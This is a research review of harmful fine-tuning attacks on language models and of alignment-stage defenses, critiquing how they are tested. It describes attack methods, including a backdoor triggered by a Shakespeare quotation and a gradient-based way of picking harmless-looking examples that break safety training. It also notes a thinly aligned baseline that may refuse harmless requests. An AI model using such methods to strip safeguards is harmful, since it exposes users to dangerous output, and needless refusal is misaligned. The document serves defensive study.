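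Huang and colleagues list building defenses for preference data as an underexplored problem. *Booster* notes in a footnote that the alignment loss could be more complicated if the provider uses reinforcement learning, but its experiments use only the supervised version.

It is feasible for researchers to align a model on much more data than Booster uses. *LoX* (2025), which proposes a defense called low-rank extrapolation, also starts from the base version of Llama-2-7B. It aligns the model with direct preference optimization, a method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The alignment sets have between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, and training makes three passes over each set. The largest set has 13 times as many distinct examples as Booster's. Over three passes, the model processes 196,800 examples, about twice as many as in Booster's alignment.

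Thin alignment could bias the standard experiment in either direction. If the alignment breaks easily, the undefended baseline will look bad and leave a defense a lot of room to improve. If a production model gave harmful answers to only 5% of prompts after the same attack, no defense could lower its score by more than five points, whereas Booster lowered the baseline's score by 25.

But aligning a model on few examples could also make a defense less effective, because the model has too little alignment for it to protect. Booster and Vaccine both did much worse with 500 safe examples than with 5,000. Vaccine's harmful score after the default attack was 28.3 with 5,000 examples and 60.2 with 500. Both defenses might therefore do even better with an alignment set as large as those used for production models.

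Research on elasticity, a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior, gives a reason to doubt this. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that the more deeply a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to that behavior when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction. The proposed explanation is that a model fits its enormous pretraining corpus much more firmly than the small amount of alignment data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the experiments as showing that models trained on more aligned data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on bad data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that models returned rapidly to baseline regardless of how many steps the original fine-tuning had lasted.

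These findings are compatible with Booster and Vaccine scoring better with a larger number of safe examples. A model that starts out safer can deteriorate faster and still be safer at the end of a short attack. But the findings do mean that a more heavily aligned model may not withstand an attack for longer. The question about production models remains open, because adding preference training and reinforcement learning is a different change from increasing the amount of one kind of training.

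### Signs of overfitting

The thin alignment may have taught the SFT baseline to refuse harmless requests. In the *Booster* paper, Huang and colleagues suspect this is why, after training on film reviews alone, the baseline labeled 99 fewer of the 872 test sentences correctly than the Booster model did. They give the same explanation for a gap in the smallest upload they tested.

| Accuracy on SST-2 | 1,000 examples, none harmful | 500 examples, 10% harmful | 1,000 examples, 10% harmful |
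|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 81.54 | 85.44 | 93.12 |
| Lisa | 86.93 | 87.04 | 92.32 |
| RepNoise | 90.25 | 90.60 | 93.00 |
| Vaccine | 90.83 | 90.37 | 93.69 |
| Booster | 92.89 | 92.66 | 93.23 |

The explanation is plausible because the alignment data contains only harmful questions, so it doesn't teach the model when to help. The two lowest scores in the first two columns also belong to the baseline and Lisa, which both start from the model aligned with plain SFT. In the earlier Vaccine experiment, the aligned model refused much less often and had no trouble with the reviews.

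Close fitting can't be the whole cause, though, because Booster fits the safe answers almost as closely as the baseline does and loses no accuracy. A simple check would be to read the 161 answers that the baseline got wrong and count the refusals. The explanation is right if most of them are refusals, but if most are wrong labels, the baseline has some other problem.

Another test in the same paper may show a related effect. The team aligned Gemma-2-9B and measured its accuracy on GSM8K before any customer fine-tuning. The model scored 13.8% with plain SFT, 13.4% with Booster, 12.8% with RepNoise and 9.5% with Vaccine. After fine-tuning on 900 GSM8K problems and 100 harmful examples, the SFT model scored 59.5%. Nine hundred problems are unlikely to have taught it that much math, so the earlier score probably understates its math ability. The safety training may have suppressed that ability,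 or the model may not have learned the answer format the test requires.

Huang and colleagues conclude that Booster does not significantly hurt general reasoning, because the model scores only 0.4 points lower with Booster than with SFT. But the table has no score for Gemma-2-9B before alignment, so it cannot show how much both methods lower the score.

Adding ordinary conversations to the alignment data would be an easy precaution. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) does this with the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, combining UltraChat, a general instruction dataset, with sets of safety examples based on BeaverTails. If the baseline were aligned this way, Booster's advantage in accuracy on clean data might well disappear, and its advantage in harmful score could grow or shrink.

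### Does the starting model matter?

The clearest evidence comes from *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025), which tests attacks on three chat models aligned in different ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat had supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, Beaver-7B had RLHF on the smaller BeaverTails release, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on four small harmful datasets and tested it on 50 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier marked as harmful, averaged over three runs for the attacked models.

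| | Before the attack | 10 examples, weaker set | 100 examples, weaker set | 10 examples, stronger set | 100 examples, stronger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.0 | 8.0 | 75.3 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| Beaver-7B | 40.0 | 48.0 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.0 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.0 |

After the weakest attack, the models were far apart, at 8%, 48% and 89%. After the strongest, the differences were within the sampling error for 50 questions. The models also differ in pretraining and developer, so the experiment can't show that RLHF itself made Llama more resistant. It does show that the starting model can matter a great deal under a weak attack but hardly at all under a strong one.

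The standard setup is best justified as a test of fine-tuning services, where providers limit the attack with filters and low learning rates. But the choice of starting model is most likely to change the result under those conditions. Thin alignment may be a smaller problem for released weights, where attackers can train as hard as they like.

Hossain and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of the same models in TamperBench, searching for the strongest settings of each attack. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models generally ended up less harmful. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.76 and its base version had 0.84. Their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. In the Llama 3 family, by contrast, the instruction-tuned models usually ended up more harmful, though the difference was very small at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

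Looking separately at refusals and the quality of harmful answers helps explain the reversal. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than the base models and gave worse answers when they complied. The base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models refused about equally often, but the instruction-tuned ones gave better answers. The same complication appears with Mistral-7B before any attack. Its base version scored 0.31 and its instruction-tuned version 0.64, probably because the base model was bad at following any instructions.

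TamperBench compares base models with vendor-aligned models, so it doesn't directly test the *Booster* baseline, which is a base model that researchers have trained to refuse. The comparison is still evidence against any general rule that vendor alignment makes a model either harder or easier to corrupt.

Even when the same team aligns models in the same way, their ranking by harmful score changes with the customer's task. Of the three undefended models in *Booster*, Qwen2-7B had the lowest harmful score on SST-2 and Gemma-2-9B had the highest. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B had the highest score, 37.9, and Gemma-2-9B scored 26.4.

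The content of the alignment data also affects how much safety a model keeps after fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* aligned models on safety examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data. The models aligned on dissimilar examples kept more of their safety at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, even when the team added other defenses during the later fine-tuning. Two groups that each align Llama-2-7B on a few thousand examples could therefore get different baselines just because they sampled different examples.

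### The same defense on different models

How much a defense lowers the harmful score may depend on the model it starts from. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested Lisa on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mixing 200 harmful BeaverTails examples into an SST-2 upload of 2,000. Lisa reduced the harmful score by 5.5 to 12.5 points, and it helped the instruction-tuned models more than their base versions. The survey suggests that earlier alignment gives Lisa a better starting point.

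These results are weak evidence. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 test prompts. That would give each score a sampling error of roughly five points, so the differences between models could be partly chance. Accuracy in the published results was only 53% to 55% on a task with two possible labels. The models had barely learned to do better than guessing, so the test is a poor guide to a working service. Without Lisa, the harmful score was 89.0 and 90.0 for the two instruction-tuned models and 88.5 for a 1-billion-parameter base model, so the vendors' alignment had given no visible protection.

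Another experiment in the same survey found a much larger difference. The team trained models to answer harmful requests that began with a Shakespeare quotation, then tried to repair the models by training them on 50 refusals. Each figure is the share of 50 such requests that a model answered.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, base | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3B, instruction-tuned | 82% | 88% |
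| Qwen-4B, base | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen-4B, instruction-tuned | 56% | 6% |

The repair worked on only one of these four models. On the base Llama, it also raised compliance from 10% to 100% on harmful requests that lacked the quotation. The attack is a backdoor, so unlike in ordinary harmful fine-tuning, a particular phrase triggers the behavior. But the result is too large to be sampling error, and it supports the survey's conclusion that a defense's effect depends on both the model's architecture and its alignment.

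Hossain and colleagues tested a tuned version of Booster against a weakened attack. It did far better on Qwen3-8B, which the vendor had already post-trained, than on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Booster can therefore work on top of a vendor's alignment, at least against a weak attack. The two models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't show that the vendor's alignment helped.

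RepNoise is similarly inconsistent among base models. In the *Booster* experiments on Qwen2-7B, it lowered the harmful score from 37.9 to 25.4 with GSM8K as the customer's task but raised it from 25.5 to 33.9 with SST-2.

Evidence on larger models is sparse. Hossain and colleagues ran LoRA attacks on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, neither of which had an added defense. Both ended up more harmful than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts, which scored 0.81 and 0.83. Above 9 billion parameters, these papers test only one protective measure, the choice of alignment data for Llama-2-13B. This gap is somewhat concerning because larger models in the elasticity experiments lost their alignment faster at first, then more slowly.

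### A fairer test

A fairer test would add the defense to a full modern alignment pipeline, with general instruction data, preference training and reinforcement learning. A team could produce four versions of one base model: thinly aligned and fully aligned, each with and without the defense. It would then run the same attacks on all four. If the defense lowered the harmful score by about as much in the thinly aligned model as in the fully aligned one, the cheaper thin-alignment setup would be a good substitute for the full pipeline, and small research groups could keep using it with more confidence.

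The team would have to decide where in the pipeline to put the defense. If it acts during supervised safety training, the preference training and reinforcement learning that follow could weaken it, much as a customer's fine-tuning might. Adding it at the end avoids that risk but could damage abilities that the earlier stages built. Ideally, the team would try both and measure general ability and refusals of harmless requests before any attack.

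The defense may also need new settings for a much larger pipeline, since its current ones were chosen for 5,000 supervised examples. In *Booster*, increasing the size of the simulated attack step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, more than twice the undefended baseline's. Huang and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation. The extra computation Booster requires would also increase greatly at the larger scale.

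The attacks should range from the default mixture to one that clearly undoes the alignment of the fully aligned model without the defense. If the default attack barely changes that undefended model, a provider may not need Booster for uploads of that kind, and only the stronger attacks can show whether the defense helps.

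## Harmful data from one source for defense, attack and test

A harmful score also depends on where the harmful data come from. In the *Booster* experiment, BeaverTails supplies the harmful examples for both the defense and the attack, as well as the test prompts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the defense and attack data have the same distribution, but they use different pairs for each. They recommend this separation in their survey, because a defense is "meaningless" if the defender already has the attack data.

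Using one source for the defense, attack and test data can bias the result in two ways. The defender has prepared with the same kind of data the attacker uses, which makes the defense look better than it would against an unfamiliar attack. The attacker has trained the model on the kind of prompt used in the test, which makes the damage look worse than it would on other prompts. This extra damage also appears in the undefended model and gives the defense more to prevent, so the two biases don't simply cancel out.

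### Different pairs, but perhaps the same questions

Different pairs can still share a question, because BeaverTails has several answers to each question. In the smaller release, Ji and colleagues collected at least three answers to every question. If a team split those pairs at random into two equal halves, each pair would have at least a 75% chance of sharing its question with a pair in the other half. Even if the team kept only the harmful answers, some pairs would still share questions, since the release has about 17,300 pairs labeled unsafe and only 7,774 questions.

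*Booster* uses the enriched version of BeaverTails, in which Rosati and colleagues added a safe answer to each harmful pair. They describe a set of 18,106 samples, but even the larger BeaverTails release has only 16,851 distinct questions, so at least 1,255 samples must repeat a question. *Booster* describes the defense and attack data as different but doesn't mention splitting them by question, so some questions may appear in both.

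Near-repeats are harder to count. Many people wrote the questions, and if two of them asked how to steal a car in slightly different words, removing exact duplicates would leave both questions.

For RepNoise, overlap between the defense and attack data seems to matter little. In their main experiments, Rosati and colleagues used the same samples for the defense and the attack, which they call the best case for the defender. They then used 5,000 samples for the defense and 5,000 different ones for the attack. Harmfulness after the attack was between 0.08 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as in the main results. In their later retest, Qi, Wei and colleagues found many of the original test items in the training data, so neither experiment tested RepNoise only on unseen items.

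### How few harmful examples Booster needs

Booster works about as well with 50 harmful examples as with 5,000. The full results show how suddenly the protection appears.

| Harmful examples in the defense | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score after the attack | 65.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

With 20 examples or fewer, the model ended up more harmful than the undefended baseline, which scored 33.7 in the main experiment. Huang and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples to approximate the attacker's training steps. That would explain why the defense failed to help, but not why it made the model more harmful.

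The result rules out the simplest concern about a shared source, which is that Booster works by memorizing thousands of examples similar to the attacker's. Fifty examples average fewer than four for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories, and the attack used different examples.

50 examples may be enough because Booster learns something common to all harmful answers. If so, it should also resist attacks with data from other sources. Another possibility is that BeaverTails is so uniform that 50 examples represent it well, and the protection might not extend beyond that dataset. One model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the original harmful answers, so they could easily have a lot in common. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every example in it comes from BeaverTails.

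RepNoise needs far more data than Booster from the same source. With 1,000 samples, it gave little or no protection against five of the six attacks that Rosati and colleagues tried. With 2,500, it held up against five of the six. Booster's smaller requirement is therefore partly due to its method or to the weaker attack, not just to the dataset.

### Attacking with unfamiliar data

In their first test of how far RepNoise generalizes, Rosati and colleagues left five categories of harm, including crime and violence, out of the defense data and then attacked with those categories. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.14 in every case, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. This is a good result, but as they point out, the attack data still came from BeaverTails.

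They then used a set of 351 toxic text continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. The table gives average harmfulness or toxicity after attacks at three learning rates.

| Defense data | Attack and test data | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
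| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic continuations | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| None | Toxic continuations | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic continuations | Toxic continuations | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic continuations | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The defense worked well only when its data came from the same source as the attack data. A defense built on toxic continuations helped against weak BeaverTails attacks but lost most of its effect at the highest learning rate. A defense built on BeaverTails barely helped against the stronger toxic attacks and made the weakest one more effective. However, this is a severe test, because continuing toxic sentences is a very different task from answering harmful questions.

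HEx-PHI is a fairer choice because it also consists of harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues had a previously attacked Llama model write harmful answers to 100 of its questions, then trained the model defended with BeaverTails on them for 25 passes, which is only about 50 optimizer steps at a batch size of 64. The defended model's harmfulness reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same kind of attack with 100 BeaverTails examples.

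The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the paper gives no undefended scores for these two attacks. Elsewhere, it reports that a similar attack with 100 BeaverTails examples raised the undefended model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. The BeaverTails attack may have been too weak to test the defense.

Another run gives better evidence that the source matters. When Rosati and colleagues extended the defense with 230 other HEx-PHI questions, harmfulness after the HEx-PHI attack fell from 0.74 to 0.01. The extension used a learning rate 15 times that of the original defense, so some of the improvement could come from the higher rate. The team concludes that RepNoise works only when the defense samples come from the attacker's domain, and thinks defenders are unlikely to have such samples.

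#### Booster and its relatives

Hu and colleagues tested both Booster and their own defense by aligning the model with BeaverTails and attacking it with other data. Accuracy on the customer's task was about 93%, which suggests the task was SST-2. The other figures are harmful scores.

| Attack data | Share of harmful data | Booster | Hu and colleagues' defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 10% | 26.8 | 1.5 |
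| RealToxicityPrompts | 30% | 28.4 | 1.9 |
| AdvBench | 10% | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| AdvBench | 30% | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Booster scored 8.3 on SST-2 when the attack used 10% BeaverTails data, so unfamiliar data appears to have done two or three times as much damage. But the table doesn't include an undefended model, so the new attacks might have been stronger against any model. The scores with the new data also hardly changed when the share of harmful data tripled, whereas doubling the share of BeaverTails data from 10% to 20% tripled Booster's score. The damage may have a cause other than unfamiliarity, such as the unusual format of the new data. AdvBench, for example, supplies only the first line of each compliant answer.

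Hu and colleagues' own defense did much better, perhaps because it reweights the examples the customer uploads and doesn't rely on predicting the attack. They argue that harmful examples from different domains conflict with the provider's safety data in similar ways.

BECON's results are more favorable to alignment-stage defenses. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* attacked it with PureBad, the 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues (2023), instead of BeaverTails. The next table compares those scores with *Booster*'s undefended scores for a BeaverTails attack. Both papers used Llama-2-7B and 10% harmful data.

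| Customer's task | Undefended, BeaverTails attack (*Booster*) | Undefended, PureBad attack | BECON, PureBad attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.7 | 15.79 | 2.73 |
| AG News | 30.7 | 14.50 | 2.96 |
| GSM8K | 23.2 | 11.30 | 2.48 |

BECON removed about 80% of the harmful answers on all three tasks, so its protection extended to a dataset not used in its training. However, the two datasets are fairly similar. The questions in PureBad and most of those in BeaverTails come from red-team data that Anthropic released, so the datasets may differ more in their answers than in their questions.

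### Testing on other prompts

In the last table, PureBad did about half as much damage as BeaverTails to undefended models on each task. We would expect this if part of the damage in the standard experiment came from the attack training the model on the same kind of question used to test it. But two different teams produced these figures, and their undefended models also differed in accuracy on GSM8K (16.1% and 11.6%), so other differences in training could explain the gap.

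Other experiments keep the attack fixed and change the test prompts. After *Panacea*'s BeaverTails attack, the undefended model scored much higher for harmfulness on BeaverTails prompts than on AdvBench. That also fits the idea that attacks do most damage on prompts similar to the attack data, but it could be harder to get harmful answers on AdvBench. In the tests of PATCHER, the order was reversed, and the undefended model gave harmful answers more often on AdvBench and HEx-PHI than on BeaverTails. Neither experiment can separate the difficulty of the prompts from their similarity to the attack.

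PATCHER's benefit carried over between test sets, unlike Vaccine's in *Panacea*. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that PATCHER reduced attack success by 59.0% on AdvBench, 44.0% on BeaverTails and 48.2% on HEx-PHI, averaged over different shares of harmful data.

Critics such as Zloczower and colleagues also attacked and tested with BeaverTails, so the high harmfulness scores they report may partly reflect test questions that resemble the attack data. This doesn't much affect their comparison with undefended models, because those models went through the same attack and test.

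### Similarity between safe data and fine-tuning data

Like the harmful answers, the safe answers used for alignment come from BeaverTails. This overlap is relevant because *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* finds that models keep more of their safety when the alignment data are less similar to the later fine-tuning data, though the size of the benefit depends on what the model is fine-tuned on.

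The team started with 7,774 BeaverTails questions and safe answers. They ran each example through a chat model without safety training and recorded its internal representation at the end of the answer. They measured the cosine similarity between these representations and those of the fine-tuning data, then aligned one model on the most similar examples, another on the least similar and a third on a random selection.

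The table gives harmful scores after fine-tuning for models aligned with 5,000 examples. SafeInstr is a defense that adds safe examples to the customer's data.

| Fine-tuning data | Added defense | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad | None | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| PureBad | SafeInstr | 46.7 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| 100 harmless lists from Alpaca | None | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
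| 100 harmless lists from Alpaca | SafeInstr | 69.7 | 66.0 | 58.7 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | None | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | SafeInstr | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 |

The scores appear to come from 300 answers each, so differences of a few points could be chance. But the least similar data did better than the most similar in 17 of 18 comparisons, across these three fine-tuning sets and two alignment sizes, with or without added defenses. The true effect might be larger, since two selections of 5,000 from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226.

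However, choosing dissimilar alignment data didn't help in the case closest to the standard attack, where the fine-tuning data were explicitly harmful and there was no added defense. Aligning on all 7,774 examples scored 64.0 after the PureBad attack, better than any selection of 5,000. A provider would therefore gain little from discarding data just because they resemble a likely attack.

These results suggest that a shared source may not always favor the defender. Training on harmful answers from the same source as the attack may help a defense, but training on safe answers from that source may make the alignment slightly easier to undo. The standard setup includes both kinds of answers, and these experiments don't measure their combined effect.

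### Attacks without harmful data

In the table above, 100 harmless lists did more damage than 100 harmful answers. A defender who collects harmful examples from many sources could therefore still miss an effective attack.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, developed a way to find such examples. For each example, they calculate the gradient it would produce in training and take its squared length, $s$. A large value marks an outlier that would change the model a lot. Because this measure favors very short answers, they also reward length, ranking examples by

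$$\log(s+1)+\log(\ell+1)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, another instruction dataset, after removing anything openly harmful. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers to HEx-PHI from 1 to 5. The average was 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for 100 random examples. PureBad averaged 3.55. Common moderation tools flagged few of the selected examples, and Lisa did not reliably prevent the damage, but adding as few as five safety examples reduced it.

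Guan and colleagues also found that training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more harmful. In the *Booster* experiment, training on 1,000 film reviews with one-word answers had almost none of this effect. The difference probably comes from the training method, since Guan and colleagues trained all the weights of a chat model and report that a lower learning rate might limit the damage. A provider using the standard settings may therefore be fairly safe from this attack.

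Booster and RepNoise both use harmful answers to prepare a model for attack, so it is not obvious how they would protect it against fine-tuning on harmless ones. Rosati and colleagues write that RepNoise defends against two attacks of this kind, but their results support this only weakly. After fine-tuning on ten "obedient agent" examples, the defended model's average harmfulness rating from GPT-4 was 3.4, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the defended model was rated more harmful than the undefended one, at 2.13 compared with 1.68.

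### Separating the effects

A better experiment would use three sources and try each of them as the defense data, the attack data and the test prompts. Let $H(d,a,t)$ be the harmful score when the defense data come from source $d$, the attack data from $a$ and the test prompts from $t$, with $d=0$ for an undefended model. The advantage of rehearsing against the right source is then

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(2,1,3)+H(1,2,3)-H(1,1,3)-H(2,2,3)\big]$$

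The positive terms in $R$ come from unfamiliar attacks and the negative terms from familiar ones. Each source appears once as defense data and once as attack data among the positive terms, and the same is true among the negative terms, so a source that only makes a stronger attack or a better defense adds nothing to $R$. The test prompts come from a third source, so they give neither kind of attack an advantage.

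The extra damage from testing on the attacker's kind of prompt has a similar form:

$$M=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0,1,1)+H(0,2,2)-H(0,1,2)-H(0,2,1)\big]$$

This removes the problem with *Panacea*'s comparison, because a difficult set of prompts lowers a positive and a negative term equally.

With three defended models and one undefended, the full design needs 12 fine-tuning runs and produces 36 scores. On the hardware in the *Booster* paper, alignment and fine-tuning would take a little over seven hours, plus time for scoring. The team should report every score, because an average could hide the fact that a defense works only on familiar data.

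Even a small dataset could serve as one of the sources. HEx-PHI has 330 questions, enough for 50 in the defense, 100 in the attack and 180 in the test. The team would have to split the data by question, remove near-duplicates across all three sources, and have one model write all the harmful answers so that writing style doesn't vary with the source. The team should also use the same safe data for every model.

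If Booster works as well when the defense, attack and test data come from three different sources as when they come from the same one, researchers could keep using BeaverTails alone with much more confidence. If it doesn't, a provider could try adding 50 examples from each new source it encounters and aligning its model again.

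## What harmful score and task accuracy measure

A harmful score depends on how researchers decide whether an answer is harmful, even when the defense, attack and test data come from separate sources. Papers on harmful fine-tuning use three methods, which can classify the same answer differently. The standard experiment also compares defenses by fine-tune accuracy, which barely differs between most of them.

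### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a test prompt asks how to get into a neighbor's house without a key, and the model replies, "Knock on the door and ask your neighbor to let you in." This reply is harmless, but one of the three methods would count it as a successful attack.

| Method | How it works | Likely score for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | A model trained on labeled examples marks each question and answer, as a pair, as harmful or safe | Safe, unless the classifier reacts to the question alone |
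| GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 rates the answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 | 1 |
| Refusal keywords | A program searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot" | Harmful, because it contains no refusal phrase |

#### Refusal keywords

A keyword search is fast and free, but it detects only refusals that use the expected words. *DIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that take images as well as text, notes that this method overestimates attack success when answers are short or incoherent.

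Hossain and colleagues read ten responses to harmful prompts from a base Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, before any attack. Nine continued the prompt without answering it, and the other was incoherent. None was a refusal, so a keyword search for refusals would probably have counted all ten as successful attacks.

The method would also wrongly count SDD's irrelevant answers as harmful, because they contain no refusal phrases. Conversely, it would count an answer as safe if it began with "I cannot recommend this, but" and then gave full instructions.

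#### Moderation classifiers

General moderation tools are poorly suited to judging whether a model's answer is harmful. Ji and colleagues tested Perspective API, a public tool for detecting toxic text, on harmful questions paired with answers from several models. Human and model evaluators rated nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers as harmless, but the tool still flagged the pairs because they contained particular words. Adding text without such words lowered its scores. For similar reasons, Rosati and colleagues trained their own classifier on BeaverTails. It reached an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier finds.

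A classifier trained on BeaverTails also learns the judgments of the dataset's annotators, some of which are debatable. *ToVo* (2024), which builds a classifier for toxic content, gives the example of questions about how to prank someone, where it is hard to say why an answer should count as unsafe without details of the prank. *DIVA* uses the same moderation model as *Booster* and warns that the model's labels may differ from human judgment on subjects such as self-harm and privacy.

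The moderation model's error rates in the survey by Huang and colleagues, 7.71% on harmful items and 3.64% on harmless ones, give a rough idea of how much this matters. If $\pi$ is the true share of harmful answers, the expected harmful score, as a proportion, is

$$(1-0.0771)\pi + 0.0364(1-\pi) = 0.0364 + 0.8865\pi$$

With errors of this size, the undefended model's score of 33.7 would correspond to a true rate of 33.9%, and Booster's score of 8.3 to 5.3%, so Booster would keep its lead.

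The correction is approximate. Under it, a perfectly safe model would score 3.6, but the undefended model scored 1.3 after training on film reviews alone. The classifier's false-positive rate must be lower for those answers, perhaps because clear refusals are easy to classify. Comparisons between defenses would be less reliable if the classifier made more mistakes on one defense's answers than on another's.

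#### GPT-4 as a judge

In the survey's appendix, Huang and colleagues say a GPT-4 judge has two advantages: its ratings accurately reflect human ones, and safety researchers already accept it, so peer reviewers are less likely to object. The second advantage is useful for getting a paper published but isn't evidence of accuracy, and the appendix gives no figure for agreement between GPT-4's ratings and human ones.

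A GPT-4 judge is reportedly too expensive for many research groups. *Booster*'s harmful-ratio table alone covers 25 fine-tuned models, so with 1,000 answers from each, the judge would have to rate 25,000 answers. Huang's group uses the moderation model, which anyone can run without paying for each answer.

A five-point scale distinguishes between degrees of harm, but which model looks safer can depend on how researchers summarize the ratings. Qi and colleagues (2023) reported the share of answers rated 5 as their harmfulness rate, while Guan and colleagues reported the average rating. If one model's answers all receive a 4 and another's are evenly split between 1 and 5, the first model has a lower harmfulness rate (0% versus 50%) but a higher average rating (4 versus 3).

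### When a broken model looks harmful

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it repeats words or produces nonsense. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* warns that its classifier sometimes marks such text as harmful. A model that can no longer write coherently may then look as if an attacker has removed its safeguards.

The team knew about this weakness when it chose the classifier. It wanted to score 64 answers after every ten training steps, and a more robust model such as Llama Guard would have made the runs too slow. The team also measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary writing, and if it doubled, the team treated the model as collapsed and counted the run as a success for the defense, whatever the harmfulness score.

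The harmfulness scores of collapsed models varied widely. The team applied SpecDef, its defense that makes fine-tuning unstable, to the RepNoise model and found many settings at which all three runs collapsed. The average scores at these settings ranged from 0.002 to 0.58. At one of these settings, the average was 0.256 and the standard deviation was 0.439. Because a score cannot be negative, one run must have scored about 0.76 and the other two almost zero.

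This experiment used a much smaller classifier than *Booster*'s moderation model, so it doesn't show that *Booster*'s scores have the same fault. Complete collapse is also unlikely in the main *Booster* results, since the attacked models still labeled about 93% of film reviews correctly. The problem is more serious when the attacker trains on harmful data alone, because there is no benign task whose accuracy could reveal the damage.

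The error could be especially misleading for a defense such as CTRAP, which is meant to make harmful training ruin the model. If the classifier marks nonsense as harmful, the defense appears to fail when it has worked as intended. If it marks nonsense as safe, a useless model gets the same score as one that refuses harmful requests. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the model still works, even if they are testing only a safety claim.

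### How useful a harmful answer is

StrongREJECT addresses a different weakness of yes-or-no scoring, which gives an incompetent harmful answer the same weight as a competent one. A judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the two ratings, the score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

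A refusal scores 0. A compliant answer rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.75. The reply about knocking on the neighbor's door should score close to 0 because it contains no harmful detail.

The separate ratings help explain differences between models. Averaged over the malicious attacks in TamperBench, the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.84 and 0.76. Their refusal rates were similar, at 10% and 12%, and Hossain and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the smaller model's less specific and less convincing answers, so its lower score is little evidence that it resisted the attacks better. In TAR's ratings, by contrast, the defended Llama model refused 38% of requests after the same kinds of attack and the undefended one refused 10%, so some of the defended model's refusals had survived.

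StrongREJECT scores also depend on which model judges the responses. Hossain and colleagues used both GPT-4o-mini with written instructions and a smaller Gemma model that researchers can run on their own hardware. The Gemma model was trained on overall scores produced with the written instructions, but it gave lower scores than GPT-4o-mini in this experiment.

| Average after malicious attacks | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
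|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| The same model with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |

CRL showed no protection against malicious attacks when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and a little when Gemma was. The defended model scored as very harmful with both, so a developer deciding whether to release it would reach the same conclusion with either judge. But the choice of judge could change whether a paper finds a small improvement over a rival defense.

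### Do the measures agree?

Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other safety tests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and a standard way to score the answers. Policy-Eval, from Qi and colleagues (2023), rates answers on a scale against companies' usage policies. SafetyGap tests whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

They ran eight attacks on each of six models and measured how much each score changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between the changes, which is 1 if two tests put all 48 results in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

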